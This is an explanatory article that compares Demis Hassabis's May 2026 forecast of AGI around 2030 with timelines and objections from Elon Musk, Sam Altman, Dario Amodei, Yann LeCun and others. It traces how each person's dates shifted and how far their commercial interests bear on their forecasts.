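# Rival forecasts of artificial general intelligence set against Demis Hassabis's 2029–2030 estimate of May 2026

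## What Hassabis forecast in May 2026 and what the press set beside it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about what exactly would count and when it will come. A forecast of its arrival, whether a year, a range or a probability, is called a timeline. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI around 2030 and possibly in 2029. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures. Over the following days news outlets printed his estimate beside other people's views. Some of those people expected AGI sooner, one of the quotations was two years old, and several people's views did not include a date.

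### The vocabulary

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers split a huge body of text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and run it through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each time, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the network further, with human ratings and with problems whose answers a computer can check, so that it follows instructions, reasons at length and uses tools such as a web browser. The weights normally stop changing when training ends, so what a user later tells the model affects its answers only while that text is part of the input. This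 is why "continual learning", the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier skills, comes up so often in the dispute.

Almost all LLMs use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates each list, layer after layer, with information from the others through a step called attention. For each token, the network scores the relevance of every token available to it, converts the scores into fractions that add up to one, and averages information from those tokens, weighted by the fractions. In "Anna lent Maria her coat because she was cold", the list for "she" can draw heavily on "Maria". Some people warn about the limits of this design.

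An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human input. It is usually an LLM run in a loop by surrounding software, called a "harness". The harness gives the model a goal, executes the actions the model writes out, such as running a program or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model, repeating this until the task is finished.

"Singularity" is a looser word. It traditionally means a point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to foresee, often because AI systems have begun to improve themselves. Hassabis uses it more plainly, to mean the arrival of full AGI and the period around it. Much of the fuss in May 2026 came from listeners who thought he meant it in the traditional sense.

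### From the keynote to Stanford

On Tuesday 19 May, Hassabis closed the opening presentation of Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference, by saying that, looking back at this time, "we will realize that we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". That phrase started the coverage. Bonifield, writing for The Verge in *Demis Hassabis said this might be the ‘foothills of the singularity.’ What?*, described a couple of hours of apps and itineraries before the event turned philosophical. The audience gasped, according to the news report *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* (2026).

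In that sentence, Hassabis was imagining people in the future looking back, but much of the coverage left that out. *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, shortens the line to "We're at the foothills of the singularity", a statement about the present. The article does, however, give the most useful account of why Hassabis used the word "singularity". A few hours after the keynote, he said that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth" and that he had wanted to be "authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI". He then defined the singularity as "the era that we're in", which, read literally, would mean it has already begun.

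Bonifield recalled an earlier Bloomberg interview in which Hassabis treated the singularity as another word for full AGI, said that the field was nowhere near it, and gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. "Foothills" is far less cautious, but his date changed much less than his tone, since even odds by 2030 and "around 2030" put the middle of the forecast in about the same place.

On Wednesday 20 May Hassabis spoke at the conference with Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news site Axios, and said that AGI would come as soon as 2030. Two days later he spoke with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, at the university's business school. Some accounts date this talk a week or more too late. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) appeared on Friday 29 May and placed the talk on the previous Friday, 22 May, and Levin said the keynote had been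 earlier that week.

Hassabis worded the forecast most exactly in his Stanford talk. In the transcript that McDowell (2026) published for the school in June, he says that AGI is only a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". The comma is an automatic transcription error; he plainly meant the year 2030. He also restored the full sentence from the keynote, explained that he had been picturing people about ten years from now, and defined the singularity as the era in and around the arrival of AGI.

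The interview that other outlets quoted most was the last to come out. On 26 May Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, based on a conversation between Hassabis and the reporter Ina Fried after his appearance at the conference, reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility. The word "still" indicates that Axios was not reporting a new central date. The estimate was then repeated as "2029 or 2030", but at Stanford he had said 2030 plus or minus a year, which also includes 2031.

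### Why 2030

To explain the date, Hassabis described what had changed in the past year, mostly with agents, but offered no model or calculation. "We can see agents really happening now," he told Axios, adding that one could imagine how useful they would be after another year. He told Albergotti that agents were beginning to work, coding was beginning to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. Hassabis, who began his career as a video game developer, told Allen that he had been using AI late at night to build small games that would once have taken many months. At Stanford he said he had been persuaded by several technologies coming together at once, some earlier than he had expected, rather than by any single advance.

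This is decent evidence that progress in 2026 was faster than at least one well-placed person expected. It is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in a particular year, because a system can become extremely useful to programmers while still lacking abilities that Hassabis's definition of AGI requires.

Axios also attributed the forecast to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. At Stanford, he said the effectiveness of transformers on language was probably the only scientific surprise to him in fifteen years. He had not foreseen that a system could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. He tentatively suggested that language contains more information about the world than linguists supposed, and that the people who rate a model's answers add a little more because their judgments reflect their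 experience of the real world. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz early in 2026, which CMSWire carried, he rejected the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end. He said the only debate in his mind was whether they are "a key component or the only component" of AGI.

Hassabis told Axios that all the leading laboratories are "quite focused on" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems accelerate the development of their own successors. In May he saw a mild form, "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive and the engineers build the next system. Models were not yet improving on their own. The Stanford Daily reported from his talk that he expects progress to quicken once such feedback loops tighten, but he has not said how much of the 2030 estimate depends on this. If much of it does, the forecast is less certain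 than it sounds, and AGI could also arrive earlier than he estimates.

Hassabis said at Stanford that, given a magic wand, he would have had AGI built in a research facility something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the best scientists checking each step. He said it might then have arrived ten years later. So his date assumes that the present race continues, both between companies and between the United States and China.

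Hassabis's own account gives readers reason to discount some of his language as showmanship. He told Axios that a few of his terms "were a little bit provocative" and that he chose them to get governments, economists and the public to prepare. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers are "way too certain", and guessed that the public detects ulterior motives, including fundraising, in the way the industry talks. Readers can fairly suspect the same of a keynote that exists to present Google's products, although Levin had the impression that Google's press team was not thrilled with the line. But the provocation was in the word "singularity", not in the year, which he had been giving in much the same form for a good while.

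### What he thinks is still missing

Hassabis's own earlier remarks are the best material for a sceptic. On stage at the same conference in May 2025, he said the industry would probably need a couple more big breakthroughs to reach AGI. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* noted that he had told the site the same thing in December 2024. But he thought reasoning models, which do more computing before they answer, might already be part of one of those breakthroughs.

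By early 2026 Hassabis was naming more specific gaps. In the Kantrowitz interview he said that nobody had solved continual learning, and that memory and the handling of context still needed work. In his interview with Albergotti he added an understanding of the physical world to the list. He could imagine a system that plans in images rather than text, as people sometimes do, and thought that AGI would almost certainly need something like it. He therefore regards models that generate video as more than toys. In his view, a system that can continue a scene plausibly has the beginnings of a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already testing such models to give its cars a kind of "imagination" for unpredictable or dangerous situations.

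Hassabis also said in October 2026 that AGI would have to differ from current models in its ability to think consistently and come up with original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). To test for originality, he has proposed what he calls the Einstein test, in which a system that knows only the physics of the early twentieth century has to discover relativity on its own.

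This list is hard to reconcile with an error bar of one year. Nobody has a good method for predicting when a breakthrough will come, so a three-year window is very narrow if AGI depends on even two of them. At Stanford, Hassabis answered that people can see which extra things the systems need, and that all the leading laboratories are working on them. He has one precedent in reasoning, which he named among the missing abilities in January 2025 and could count as partly done by that May. If continual learning went the same way, 2030 would look reasonable. But reasoning improved through more training and more computing on existing models, and it is an open question whether the remaining abilities can be achieved that way.

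### How the estimate got shorter

In October 2026 a Wall Street Journal profile by Ben Cohen put Hassabis's timeline back in the headlines. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that in early August he had handed over the daily running of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, with the future of AGI as his main concern. He told the Journal: "It's soon. I'm updating nearer and nearer." His window was now two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, in India's Free Press Journal, worked this out as roughly 2028 or 2029.

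Outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier forecasts. 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that Hassabis said for a long time that AGI was at least five to ten years off, cut this to three to five years at the start of 2026, and then to two to three. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), published by the Shanghai news site The Paper, reports instead that he said in April 2026 that AGI within five years was very likely, with computing power as the main bottleneck, and narrowed this to three to five years at Stanford two months later. Kanchwala noted that other outlets reported longer timelines from him at Davos and at the India AI Impact Summit in February, and concluded that exactly how his forecast changed is in dispute.

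Some of this is simple error, since the Stanford talk took place in May and Hassabis named a year there, not a number of years. The QbitAI article shows his estimates shrinking step by step, but it dates the shorter ones too late. Hassabis told an interviewer in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, a year before he supposedly came down to that figure. In May 2025, on stage with the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, he had to choose between before and after 2030. Brin chose just before, and Hassabis chose just after. His earlier statements are vaguer. At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, he spoke of "very capable, very general systems in the next few years". Fortune (2023) reported this as a forecast on the early side, though he did not quite say that such systems would be AGI.

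Three to five years from January 2025 means 2028 to 2030. The same words in January 2026 mean 2029 to 2031, which is exactly "2030 plus or minus a year", so the supposed narrowing at Stanford did not change the forecast. Even "five to ten years", if he was still saying it in 2025, starts at 2030. Someone who never changes his mind about 2030 will say "five years" in 2025 and "four years" in 2026, and journalists will report that his timeline is shrinking. This is roughly what happened for most of the period from January 2025 to May 2026, and his confidence seems to have grown more than his date moved.

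Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years, by contrast, covers late 2028 to late 2029, so it ends before 2030, the central year of his May estimate. The middle of his forecast moved about a year earlier in five months, a real revision but a modest one compared with "from ten years to two".

The reports contain little about what prompted the forecast. 澎湃新闻 linked it partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis also leads, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. The funding is evidence that investors believe in AI for drug design, but it has very little bearing on whether a machine will soon have the full range of human abilities.

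### The views the press put beside his

Soon after the keynote, the AI news site The Decoder presented the views of three researchers together in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. It reported that Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, with "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed" to follow. It also cited a LinkedIn post by LeCun, now at AMI Labs, which argued that current LLMs are not intelligent because intelligence shows in handling new problems without prior training. The third researcher, Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he still finds them unable to learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

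Neither LeCun nor Vinyals named a year in The Decoder's article. LeCun's claim is about the nature of present systems, so a person could accept it and still expect AGI by 2030 from some other kind of system. Vinyals hardly disagrees with Hassabis, whose own list of gaps includes the inability to learn from experience and the lack of original discoveries. Any disagreement in the article is between the two Google researchers and LeCun, over how far the present approach can go.

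The Indian broadcaster NDTV, in an article published the week after the keynote, drew on the Axios interview and reported that Hassabis expected AGI in three to four years. It then presented Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as expecting it even sooner, "possibly within the next two years". Musk's forecast dated from 2024, when he said that AI smarter than the smartest human was probably coming "next year, within two years", which meant 2025 or 2026. By late May 2026 that window had about seven months left, but a reader of the NDTV summary would naturally have counted two years from the day of reading and arrived at 2028. By that summer Musk was going further than Hassabis's remark about the foothills. Axios quoted him in August as saying that "We are in the Singularity", and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said much the same on a podcast in July.

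NDTV took Altman's forecast from the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where he said that AI could reach superintelligence within two years, or by 2028. The article treated this as equivalent to AGI. Superintelligence ordinarily means ability well beyond the human level, so Altman was predicting more than Hassabis, and sooner. NDTV also reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be "better than humans at almost everything" not much after 2027, but it gave no date for the remark. Kanchwala, relying on another outlet, traced very similar words to Davos in January 2025, when Amodei spoke of two to three years. If NDTV's quotation comes from then, the estimate was sixteen months old when NDTV printed it, and the period it covered would end in early 2028.

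Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the Indian company AiEnsured, was the only person in the two articles who was clearly answering Hassabis. NDTV asked him for a comment, and he was "not too optimistic on this reduced timeline". He objected that transformers alone cannot reproduce some realistic human behaviour, and that original training data is running short as AI-generated material mixes into it. NDTV, which had also cited Musk in support of a faster timeline, backed the point about data with another of his old remarks, from early 2025, that AI training had used up the sum of human knowledge.

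At the far end of the range, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that AGI "could be 300 years away" because researchers may be "dealing in the wrong kind of stuff". He seems to have meant the number to illustrate how wrong they might be. *best thing i read this week* (2025) excerpted his interview in October 2025, more than seven months before the keynote, so he could not have been replying to what Hassabis said in May.

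| Who | The claim | When first said | Is it a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year | May 2026 in this form; "just after" 2030 in May 2025 | Yes, a range without a stated probability |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years" | 2024 | Yes: 2025 or 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | AI better than humans at almost everything, not much after 2027 | Probably January 2025 | Yes, for a differently worded goal |
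| Sam Altman | Superintelligence possible within two years | February 2026 | Yes: 2028, as a possibility |
| Yann LeCun | Current LLMs are not intelligent | LinkedIn post of May 2026; his doubts about LLMs are older | No |
| Oriol Vinyals | Models are strong at code and mathematics but cannot yet learn from experience | May 2026 | No |
| Srinivas Padmanabhuni | Transformers and the supply of original data are not enough for so short a timeline | May 2026 | No, an objection to someone else's date |
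| Rodney Brooks | AGI "could be 300 years away" | By October 2025 | Barely: a "could", to illustrate an argument about method |

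## Elon Musk and others who expected AGI sooner

The Musk quotation that NDTV set beside Hassabis's forecast comes from a live interview on X on 8 April 2024. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked Musk when AGI would arrive. Musk said that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", then "it's probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLive, 2024).

Two years from that Monday ended on 8 April 2026, six weeks before Hassabis's keynote, so on its plainest reading the forecast had already failed when NDTV used it in May as a bold alternative to 2030. It was still open only on a generous reading, in which "within two years" runs to the last day of 2026. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quoted Musk giving an earlier date elsewhere in the interview. He expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the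 end of next year", meaning the end of 2025.

### Musk's dates in order

Musk has been predicting when AGI will arrive since at least 2017. That year, in response to a study's forecast that AI would outperform humans at everything by 2060, he guessed 2030 to 2040, according to Mehta (2026) in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. In 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a site that collects AI predictions. He then became more cautious. In 2022 Fortune reported that he had told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Cheddar reported that he gave the same date in 2023.

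In the interview with Tangen, Musk brought his date forward by about four years. A month later Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, asked him online how long it would be until AGI, and Musk replied "Next year". Gizmodo (2025) returned to that exchange in December 2025, a few weeks before that forecast expired, because Musk had just named a new date. Moho Amer (2025) reported in *Elon Musk Pushes Back AGI Timeline to 2026* that Musk had said his company xAI could achieve AGI as early as 2026.

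He said the same to Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and podcast host: "I think we'll hit AGI next year in 2026." The Singju Post (2026) dates its transcript to 6 January 2026, but Musk calls 2026 "next year" and Diamandis mentions a survey from mid-December, so they must have recorded it in the second half of December 2025. Musk added that he had been saying this for a while. That is half true: his earlier forecast of "within two years" included 2026, but twice in 2024 he had also said 2025.

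The 2025 forecasts failed by Musk's own definition, and the best evidence is what he said about Starship, the giant rocket that his company SpaceX is developing. In the Diamandis interview he described it as work "at the limit of biological intelligence" and said that "AI can't do rocket engineering yet", though it might be meaningfully helpful in a year. If human engineers were doing work that AI could not do, AI was not smarter than the smartest human, as his definition required.

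Musk softened his forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to Akram's *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (2026), he said AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of the year, and PPC Land (2026) gave 2027 as his latest date. On 31 August he wrote on X that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding work that involves "shaping atoms". He was replying to Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026). In September he told the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to Mehta.

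Then, on 22 November, he announced that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". srmanuel (2026) shared the post in *Welcome to the Singularity*, a thread on an American political forum. The announcement is hard to reconcile with what he had told Chollet two months before, since a superintelligence would already outperform humans in all or most fields. In another post that day, he wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety gain in Tesla's driving software, which is not superintelligence. Musk also uses "singularity" differently from Hassabis. He told Diamandis that "We're in the singularity" in the same conversation in which he predicted AGI for the following year.

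| Said | The forecast | Deadline | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms humans at everything around 2030 to 2040 | 2040 | Open |
| 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years | 2025 | Missed |
| 2022 | AGI most likely by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | December 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human within two years | April 2026, or December 2026 read generously | Missed on the strict reading |
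| May 2024 | AGI "next year" | December 2025 | Missed |
| December 2025 | AGI in 2026 | December 2026 | Under four weeks left; Musk says superintelligence is here |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, possibly by the end of 2026, by 2027 at the latest | December 2027 | Open |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | December 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | AI beats all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 | December 2028 | Open |

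Musk's forecast for 2026 is harder to score than his forecast for 2025, because AI systems improved a great deal during the year and he never specified a test for "smarter". One person can be better than another at chess but worse at everything else, and Musk's definition leaves unclear which abilities to compare.

Commentators disagree about which way Musk's dates are moving. Mehta wrote that Musk's timeline keeps shrinking and listed the Davos forecast as another step forward, although it moved the date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, took the opposite view. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) treated the August post as the 2024 forecast with the date quietly pushed back from 2025 to 2027. Both have a point, because the dates came closer between 2017 and 2024, with an exception in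 2020, and have since moved back by nearly a year each year. Marcus is a little unfair to treat the two forecasts as the same, since the August version leaves out physical work but requires superhuman performance at everything else.

Musk's second forecast, that AI will exceed all humans put together, has also moved later. In April 2024 he expected this in five years, or 2029. At Davos he put it at 2030 or 2031. In July 2026 he told The Economist it was roughly five years off, according to a forum summary by SmokingJoe (2026), *Elon Musk on AI*. The headline of an article the next day, Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, left out that he meant the sum of human intelligence. This made it seem that Musk had moved his forecast for AI that surpasses an individual human from 2026 to 2031.

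Hassabis speculated in early 2024 that AGI could come by 2030, according to *How soon will machines outsmart humans?*, a newspaper article from the week of the Tangen interview, reposted by Today in the Markets. Two years later he was still saying 2030, while Musk had moved his forecast from 2025 to 2026, and then to 2027 or 2028.

### The case for a date this early

Musk's record is poor, but he does have reasons for his forecasts. In April 2024 he told Tangen that the computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months, with many advances in software as well. Growth of tenfold a year would mean more than fifty times as much hardware after the 21 months to the end of 2025, and tenfold every nine months would mean about two hundred times as much. LLMs had improved for years largely because developers trained bigger networks on more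 text with more computing power, so anyone who believed another fiftyfold increase was coming had good reason to expect a lot from it.

By the time Musk spoke to Diamandis, he had added an argument about efficiency. He thinks a model could be about a hundred times more intelligent than current models of the same file size, which depends mainly on the number of weights. That gain would come from better algorithms alone, and better computers and bigger budgets would add to it. He put the combined effect at roughly a tenfold improvement per year "for the foreseeable future". He gave no measurement to support the hundredfold figure, though as head of xAI he has seen more of the relevant experiments than most people who doubt him.

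His third reason is that AI is speeding up its own development. At a conference in March 2026 he said that "Every successive model is built by the one before it". TeamDay's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that people still had a part in the process, but that he expected full automation by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Two months later Hassabis described the same process, without a deadline, as "soft self-improvement". If Musk is right, this matters more than the hardware, because the growth rate, which is constant in ordinary exponential growth, would rise as the models improved. Forecasts extrapolated from past progress would then put AGI too late.

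People with short timelines also point out that capabilities have kept arriving earlier than expected. Cheddar noted in 2024 that many experts had brought their AGI forecasts forward since the first capable chatbots appeared. Hassabis said at Stanford that some technologies had arrived before he expected them. Altman told an interviewer around the start of September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought "we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but that he now thought it might happen. This is a fair argument against people who expected slow progress, but it supports Musk less, because his own predicted dates for AGI have so far been too early.

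The weakness in the argument from growth is that nobody knew how much hardware AGI would need. Fifty times more hardware would get a developer to AGI by 2025 only if AGI needed no more than that, so the forecast could be wrong by a decade even if all its growth rates were right.

Musk's own figures also cast doubt on how long the growth can last. He told Tangen in 2024 that electricity was holding AI back, and warned at Davos that the industry would soon make "more chips than we can turn on". He told Diamandis that Tesla's next training cluster, Cortex 2, would use half a gigawatt, and that average American electricity use was half a terawatt, a thousand times as much. A cluster growing tenfold a year would need the entire national supply in three years unless its chips became far more efficient, and chip efficiency improves by much less than tenfold a year. His long-term answer is solar-powered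 satellites full of AI chips, with a million tons launched each year at 100 kilowatts per ton. That depends on reusing Starship as routinely as an airliner, and as of December 2025 SpaceX had reused only the booster. The satellites would therefore come too late to support a forecast of AGI in 2026 or 2027.

The self-improvement argument also has an oddity, which Diamandis's co-host, Dave Blundin, pointed out. If AGI arrives in 2026 and starts improving its own algorithms a thousandfold or more, he argued, then 2030 is a "way pessimistic" date for AI to exceed all humans combined. Musk did not really answer. The wait for chips and electricity could explain the delay, but it would also slow the automated research that is supposed to bring AGI so soon.

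Marcus objects that AI has barely moved the world economy. Musk attributes this to inertia. He told Diamandis that AI could already do half or more of the jobs that consist of handling information, but that companies would carry on as before until a rival run mostly by AI forced them to change. He compared this to the way one laptop with a spreadsheet now does calculations that once took buildings full of clerks, and said that a spreadsheet with even a few cells worked out by hand could not compete with a fully automatic one. Slow adoption does happen, but it is a weak defence of the forecast, because economic figures would be equally flat if the AI could not yet do the jobs.

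Musk expects AGI in 2026 but thinks robots will take longer to master surgery. He told Diamandis that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be a better surgeon than the best humans within three years, and almost certainly within four. He reasons that AI software, AI chips and mechanical dexterity are each improving exponentially, that a robot's usefulness is the product of the three, and that robots will eventually build more robots, though they do not yet.

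### What Altman and Amodei forecast

Altman and Amodei have made a different kind of forecast from Musk, and neither has moved his dates as Musk has. The coverage in May 2026 nonetheless grouped the three together.

Altman avoided giving a date in 2024. At Davos that January, he said AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future", and when someone asked when AI might outperform an individual across many areas, he said he could not name a date and was no longer sure what the term AGI meant. A year later he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", a claim about method that included no year. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* cited a New York Times report that, just before the inauguration, Altman had privately told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during the new presidential term, which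 ends in January 2029.

That makes the 2028 date in his February 2026 speech in India less of a leap than it looked. NDTV's report puts only the word "superintelligence" in quotation marks; the two years are the broadcaster's paraphrase. If he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, he kept roughly the same year for a more ambitious goal. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Altman already thought the world was starting to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence. But in September Altman said only that it "may happen", which is much weaker than a forecast for 2028.

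Amodei has been more consistent about the date, while the level of ability he predicts has risen. By April 2024 he had said that AI could match a "generally well-educated human" within two or three years, so by 2027 at the latest, but he declined to say when it might exceed people. In a Wall Street Journal interview at Davos in January 2025, he was "relatively confident" that the next two or three years would bring models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything". That interview is very probably the source of NDTV's undated line about 2027. His full sentence describes assistants that enter the workplace and gradually improve, with no single moment at which AGI arrives.

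A year later, again at Davos, he was more specific. Kahn reports him saying that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. The deadline for Nobel-level research is therefore January 2028, which is also the latest month in his 2025 forecast. On the same stage, Hassabis gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, as he did to Bloomberg. Their dates differ by two or three years, partly because they are forecasting different things. Hassabis wants a machine that can come up with important conjectures of its own as well as prove other people's, and that has the full range of human abilities. A system could do Nobel-level research in several fields without having that full range.

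### Whether the forecasters' interests matter

All three men run companies that need a lot of outside money, and the prospect of AGI within a few years helps them raise it. Today in the Markets pointed out that when Musk spoke to Tangen in 2024, he was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI. Cheddar noted that Tangen's fund was one of the largest investors in Tesla. Marcus argues that Musk's wrong predictions are always ones that raise his share price, such as a decade of promises about driverless cars, and that technology reporters mostly print the predictions without checking his record. He criticizes Altman in much the same way, and reprinted a post that put OpenAI's agreements to buy computing power at $750 billion through 2030. Commitments of that size make sense only if AI becomes enormously valuable quite soon.

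A person can profit from a forecast and still be right, since their motive doesn't affect whether computing power grew tenfold. Laboratory heads also see models months before the public does, so their opinions could reflect information that nobody else has.

That reply is a better defence of the arguments than of the testimony. A forecast's value as testimony depends on whether the speaker would have said something else if the facts were different. If a chief executive would predict AGI within two years whether or not it was coming, his prediction gives listeners no reason to change their minds. Musk made roughly this prediction in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and at least the first was wrong. His predicted dates are therefore very weak evidence, and his claims about hardware and automated research need support other than his word.

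Financial interest also does not reliably predict what these people say about AGI. Altman had a reason to be vague in 2024, because parts of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, would lapse once OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Less than a month later, according to Gizmodo, it emerged that he was secretly building his own AI project. Hassabis worked for a company with as much at stake as any of theirs and kept to 2030. Commercial pressure may explain why no head of a leading laboratory says 2050, but it does not explain why their forecasts differ. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun said AGI was decades away while Meta, then his employer, was spending heavily on LLMs, which is a point in his favour, but he has since founded a company that depends on his being right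 about LLMs.

Axios complained early in 2025 that "a few years" is near enough to excite people but far enough away that most of them will have forgotten the prediction when it falls due, so the speaker can make it again. This fits Musk, who since 2024 has kept predicting AGI in about one or two years. It does not fit Amodei, whose outer limit was early 2028 in both of his Davos forecasts, or, so far, Altman. Amodei's claim about software developers is the first of his to fall due, in January 2027, and it is specific enough for anyone to check.

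## Yann LeCun's argument that current language models are not intelligent

In a LinkedIn post in May 2026, LeCun argued that current LLMs are not intelligent, The Decoder reported. He said real intelligence lies in solving new problems without any prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills. He supported this by paraphrasing Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who studied how children learn to think: intelligence is "what you do when you don't know", not what you already know. The post was not about when AGI will arrive.

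LeCun won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and spent about twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), a Paris company trying to build an alternative to LLMs. The post repeated a view he had given in talks all year. In an April lecture he said that "AI sucks" and that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The interview *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* has a shorter version of this view in its headline, "Intelligence really is about learning".

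The distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one is sound, but "without any prior training" cannot be meant literally. A person who solves an unfamiliar puzzle draws on decades of experience, and LeCun's own systems train on a great deal of video before they perform any task. It is more useful to ask how much a problem can differ from a system's previous experience before the system fails. That is a matter of degree, and the new mathematics that LLMs produced in 2026 makes it harder to defend the claim that they are simply not intelligent.

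The Decoder also mentions that LeCun has argued "even with a Deepmind researcher" that child-like learning needs something other than LLMs. This most likely refers to a public debate in late 2025 with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind who took the other side, rather than to a joint paper. LeCun did co-write a paper on a closely related subject, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), but with the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley.

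### The dates LeCun has given

LeCun has given dates elsewhere, and they are closer to Hassabis's than the coverage suggested. While he worked at Meta, he described AGI as decades away. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which means about 2034 at the latest. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years, or by January 2030 at the latest, nobody sensible would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. As of December 2026, LLMs are still the central component of the leading laboratories' products.

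A year later, again at Davos, LeCun said that training LLMs, or training on text alone, would "never" produce human-level intelligence, as Kahn reported. He does expect human-level machines, but from a different kind of system.

AMI Labs' own schedule gives a rough idea of when. Its leaders do not expect a product they can sell for about five years, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which means around 2031 if they were counting from the company's launch. A first product is not AGI, so LeCun presumably expects AGI later than that, but "several years, if not a decade" from 2024 still overlaps with Hassabis's 2029 to 2031. The two men disagree much more about how to build AGI than about when it will come. (They have also argued about whether "general" is even the right word for human intelligence.)

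### How much text can teach

LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. At Davos in 2026, he said LLMs have done so well "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. Waymo's driverless cars operate only in certain areas. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he adds that no machine can do what a house cat can. He does not think training on pictures as well as text is enough, because developers turn the pictures into tokens and mix them with the text, and he thinks this loses most of the important physical information.

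LeCun supports the argument with a calculation, which The Decoder reported from his debate with Brown. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion words, which a person would need half a million years to read. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data through sight, about 100 trillion bytes, because the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. Yet the child learned about gravity and the permanence of objects within months, while the LLM still struggles with simple physical tasks.

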